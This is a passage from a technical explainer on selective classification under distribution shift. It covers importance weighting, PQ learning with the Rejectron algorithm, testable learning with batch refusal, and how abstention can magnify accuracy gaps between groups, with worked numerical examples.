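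Importance weighting requires three conditions. First, the correct label for a given input must stay the same, which rules out unseen classes. Second, developers must know the density ratio between new and old inputs. They can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two apart, but any error in the estimate carries over into the guarantee, and the ratio is difficult to estimate for images. Third, the old and new distributions must overlap. If the new scanner produces images unlike any in the calibration set, the ratio is infinite for those images, and no calibration image can be reweighted to represent them.

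An upper limit on the ratio is useful even when the ratio itself is unknown. If no input has become more than five times as common, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong can grow at most fivefold. In the example, this share was 2.9% before the shift, so it could not exceed 14.5% afterward, and it rose to 10.5%.

When the shift only changes how common known groups are, developers do not need weights. The selective risk of a mixture is an average of the selective risks of its groups, so a threshold that meets the target within every group meets it for every mixture of them. But this approach requires enough labelled images from each group, and it gives no protection if the hard images become harder.

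### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues drop the requirement of overlap. In PQ learning, P is the training distribution and Q is the new one, and the two may differ in any way. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it accepts. The aim is to keep two numbers small:

- the share of inputs from P that the system rejects
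- the share of inputs from Q that the system accepts and gets wrong

The theorem assumes two classes and a true labelling function f that is the same under P and Q, makes no labelling mistakes and belongs to a known family of classifiers. The family's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way, must be finite. Then, for any P and Q, with probability at least 1 − δ the first share is at most ε and the second at most 2ε, where

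ε = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works by looking for disagreement:

1. Train h on the labelled inputs.
2. Search the family for a classifier c that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If the disagreement covers more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which c and h differ, and repeat the search.
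4. Otherwise, stop.

The true function f is in the family and agrees with h on the training inputs. If the system accepted more than a share ε of the new inputs while h was wrong on them, f would be a suitable c and the search would continue. When the search stops, accepted errors therefore make up at most a share ε of the unlabelled batch. The algorithm also never rejects a training input, so generalisation theory implies that it rarely rejects other inputs from P.

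Many copies of one misclassified image trigger rejection if another classifier in the family fits the training data and labels that image differently. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified, unsupervised version on handwritten letters. With a classifier trained on lower-case letters, it achieved high accuracy and rejected mostly capitals or repeated errors.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. For a linear classifier on nine features (d = 10), with a million labelled and a million unlabelled inputs and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.034, so the theorem allows errors on 6.8% of the new inputs. The d of a modern network typically exceeds the number of training images, and the bound is then too loose to guarantee anything. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no learner can make the sum of the two shares shrink faster than √(d/n).

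Each search in step 2 must find the classifier with the fewest errors on an artificial dataset in which the training inputs carry a large weight. There are at most 1/ε rounds, or 29 in this example. But Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that finding the best classifier is NP-hard even for some very simple families. Developers can use ordinary network training instead, but they then lose the guarantee.

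Imperfect labels weaken the result further. If the best classifier in the family still errs on a fraction η of each distribution, the error and rejection rates cannot both be much smaller than √η. With η at 1%, at least one of them can be about 10%.

The theorem also does not limit selective risk directly, since it divides the errors by all new inputs and not just the accepted ones. If the system accepts only half of the new inputs, errors on 6.8% of them mean a selective risk of 13.6%. How many it accepts depends on the shift:

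rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It is 0.4 when the hard group grows from 10% to 50%. When the distance is 1, the limit is useless, and the system may reject everything.

Kalai and Kanade remove some of this cost by charging a fixed loss c for each rejection, as in Chow's rule, and 1 for each error. Their method chooses the rejections that minimise the worst loss over all classifiers in the family that fit the training labels. The expected loss on the new inputs is then at most

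c × total variation distance + 2d × log₂(3n) / n

With c = 0.2, a distance of 0.4 and the same d and n, this limit is about 0.08, nearly all of it from the first term. They also prove a tighter version for inputs that have become at most k times as common, in which the first term disappears and the second grows by a factor of k. With k = 5, the limit falls to about 0.002. So rejection is mainly useful for inputs that the training data hardly covered. The method can improve on √(d/n) because it does not have to keep rejections on P low separately. It still assumes perfect labels from a known family and the same kind of search for the best classifier.

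Other work applies the disagreement idea beyond this setting. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) takes Rejectron as the main motivation for a practical test of whether a shift is harmful. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to systems that imitate an expert over many steps, such as a self-driving car that should pull over in an unfamiliar blizzard. The method requires unlabelled recordings of the expert in the new environment. If the two environments share no states, the problem has no solution without the option to stop, because even unlimited labelled data from the first environment would not determine the expert's actions in the second.

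### Refusing the whole batch

A guarantee is easier to achieve if the system may refuse an entire batch of new inputs. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require two properties to hold with high probability. If the learner accepts the batch, its classifier must have error at most ε on the new distribution. And if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner must accept the batch.

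One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of features. It rejects the batch if any moment of the new inputs, up to a chosen degree, is too far from its training value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies the new inputs by the polynomial's sign. The polynomial's squared error is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, a low error on the training inputs therefore implies a low error on the new ones.

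For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, Klivans and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε. But the training inputs must follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution, and raw images do not. For some richer families, such as convex sets, they prove that any algorithm of this kind needs time exponential in the number of features.

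The second property requires acceptance only when there is no shift, so the early algorithms could refuse a batch over a tiny one. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) adds a tolerance and requires the learner to accept when the shift is below it. It also shows that any PQ learner can provide such a test, by refusing the batch when the learner would reject too many of its inputs.

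Refusing a batch means refusing its easy cases too. In the two-group example, a hospital could have 500 easy images refused because the other group, also 500 images, had become too common, even though there were only 5 errors among the accepted images. That may be acceptable for a new scanner that someone can inspect the same day, but hardly for a clinic with a steady stream of patients.

### The cost of rejection

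Even without shift, many rejections are unnecessary. In *ShiftGuard*, the entropy rule with a 5% target rejected 1,518 of the 10,000 test images, of which the classifier had labelled 984 correctly. On ImageNet, SGR with the same target rejected more than half of the images, and with a 2% target its coverage was only 26%. A stricter target therefore makes sense only if people are available to review the rejected images and make fewer errors on them than the classifier would. Shift gives these reviewers more work and also makes the automatic answers less reliable.

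Rejection also affects some groups more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which a classifier can rely on a misleading cue. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be untreated.

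As Jones and colleagues raised the threshold, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy benefited less or not at all. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the network classified portraits by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system rejected more portraits. Monte Carlo dropout and softmax confidence gave similar results.

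They explain this with the margin, which is the confidence of a right prediction and minus the confidence of a wrong one. A threshold t accepts predictions with margins above t or below −t. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 1.5 in a large group and −0.5 in a small one that makes up 5% of the inputs:

| | Accuracy at t = 0 | Accuracy at t = 1 | Coverage at t = 1 |
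|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Small group | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| All inputs | 90% | 97% | 68% |

Average accuracy is high, but the small group gets fewer answers and a larger share of them are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal one, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below. A certified average does not measure this difference between groups, and the guarantee would fail if the small group became more common.

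As a remedy, they tested training the classifier to minimise the loss of its worst group. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any rejection, and the worst group's accuracy then improved as coverage fell. The method requires group labels during training, which a hospital may not have. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning to make up for training data that leaves some people out, because rejecting some groups more often than others can itself do harm. They recommend collecting more diverse data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.
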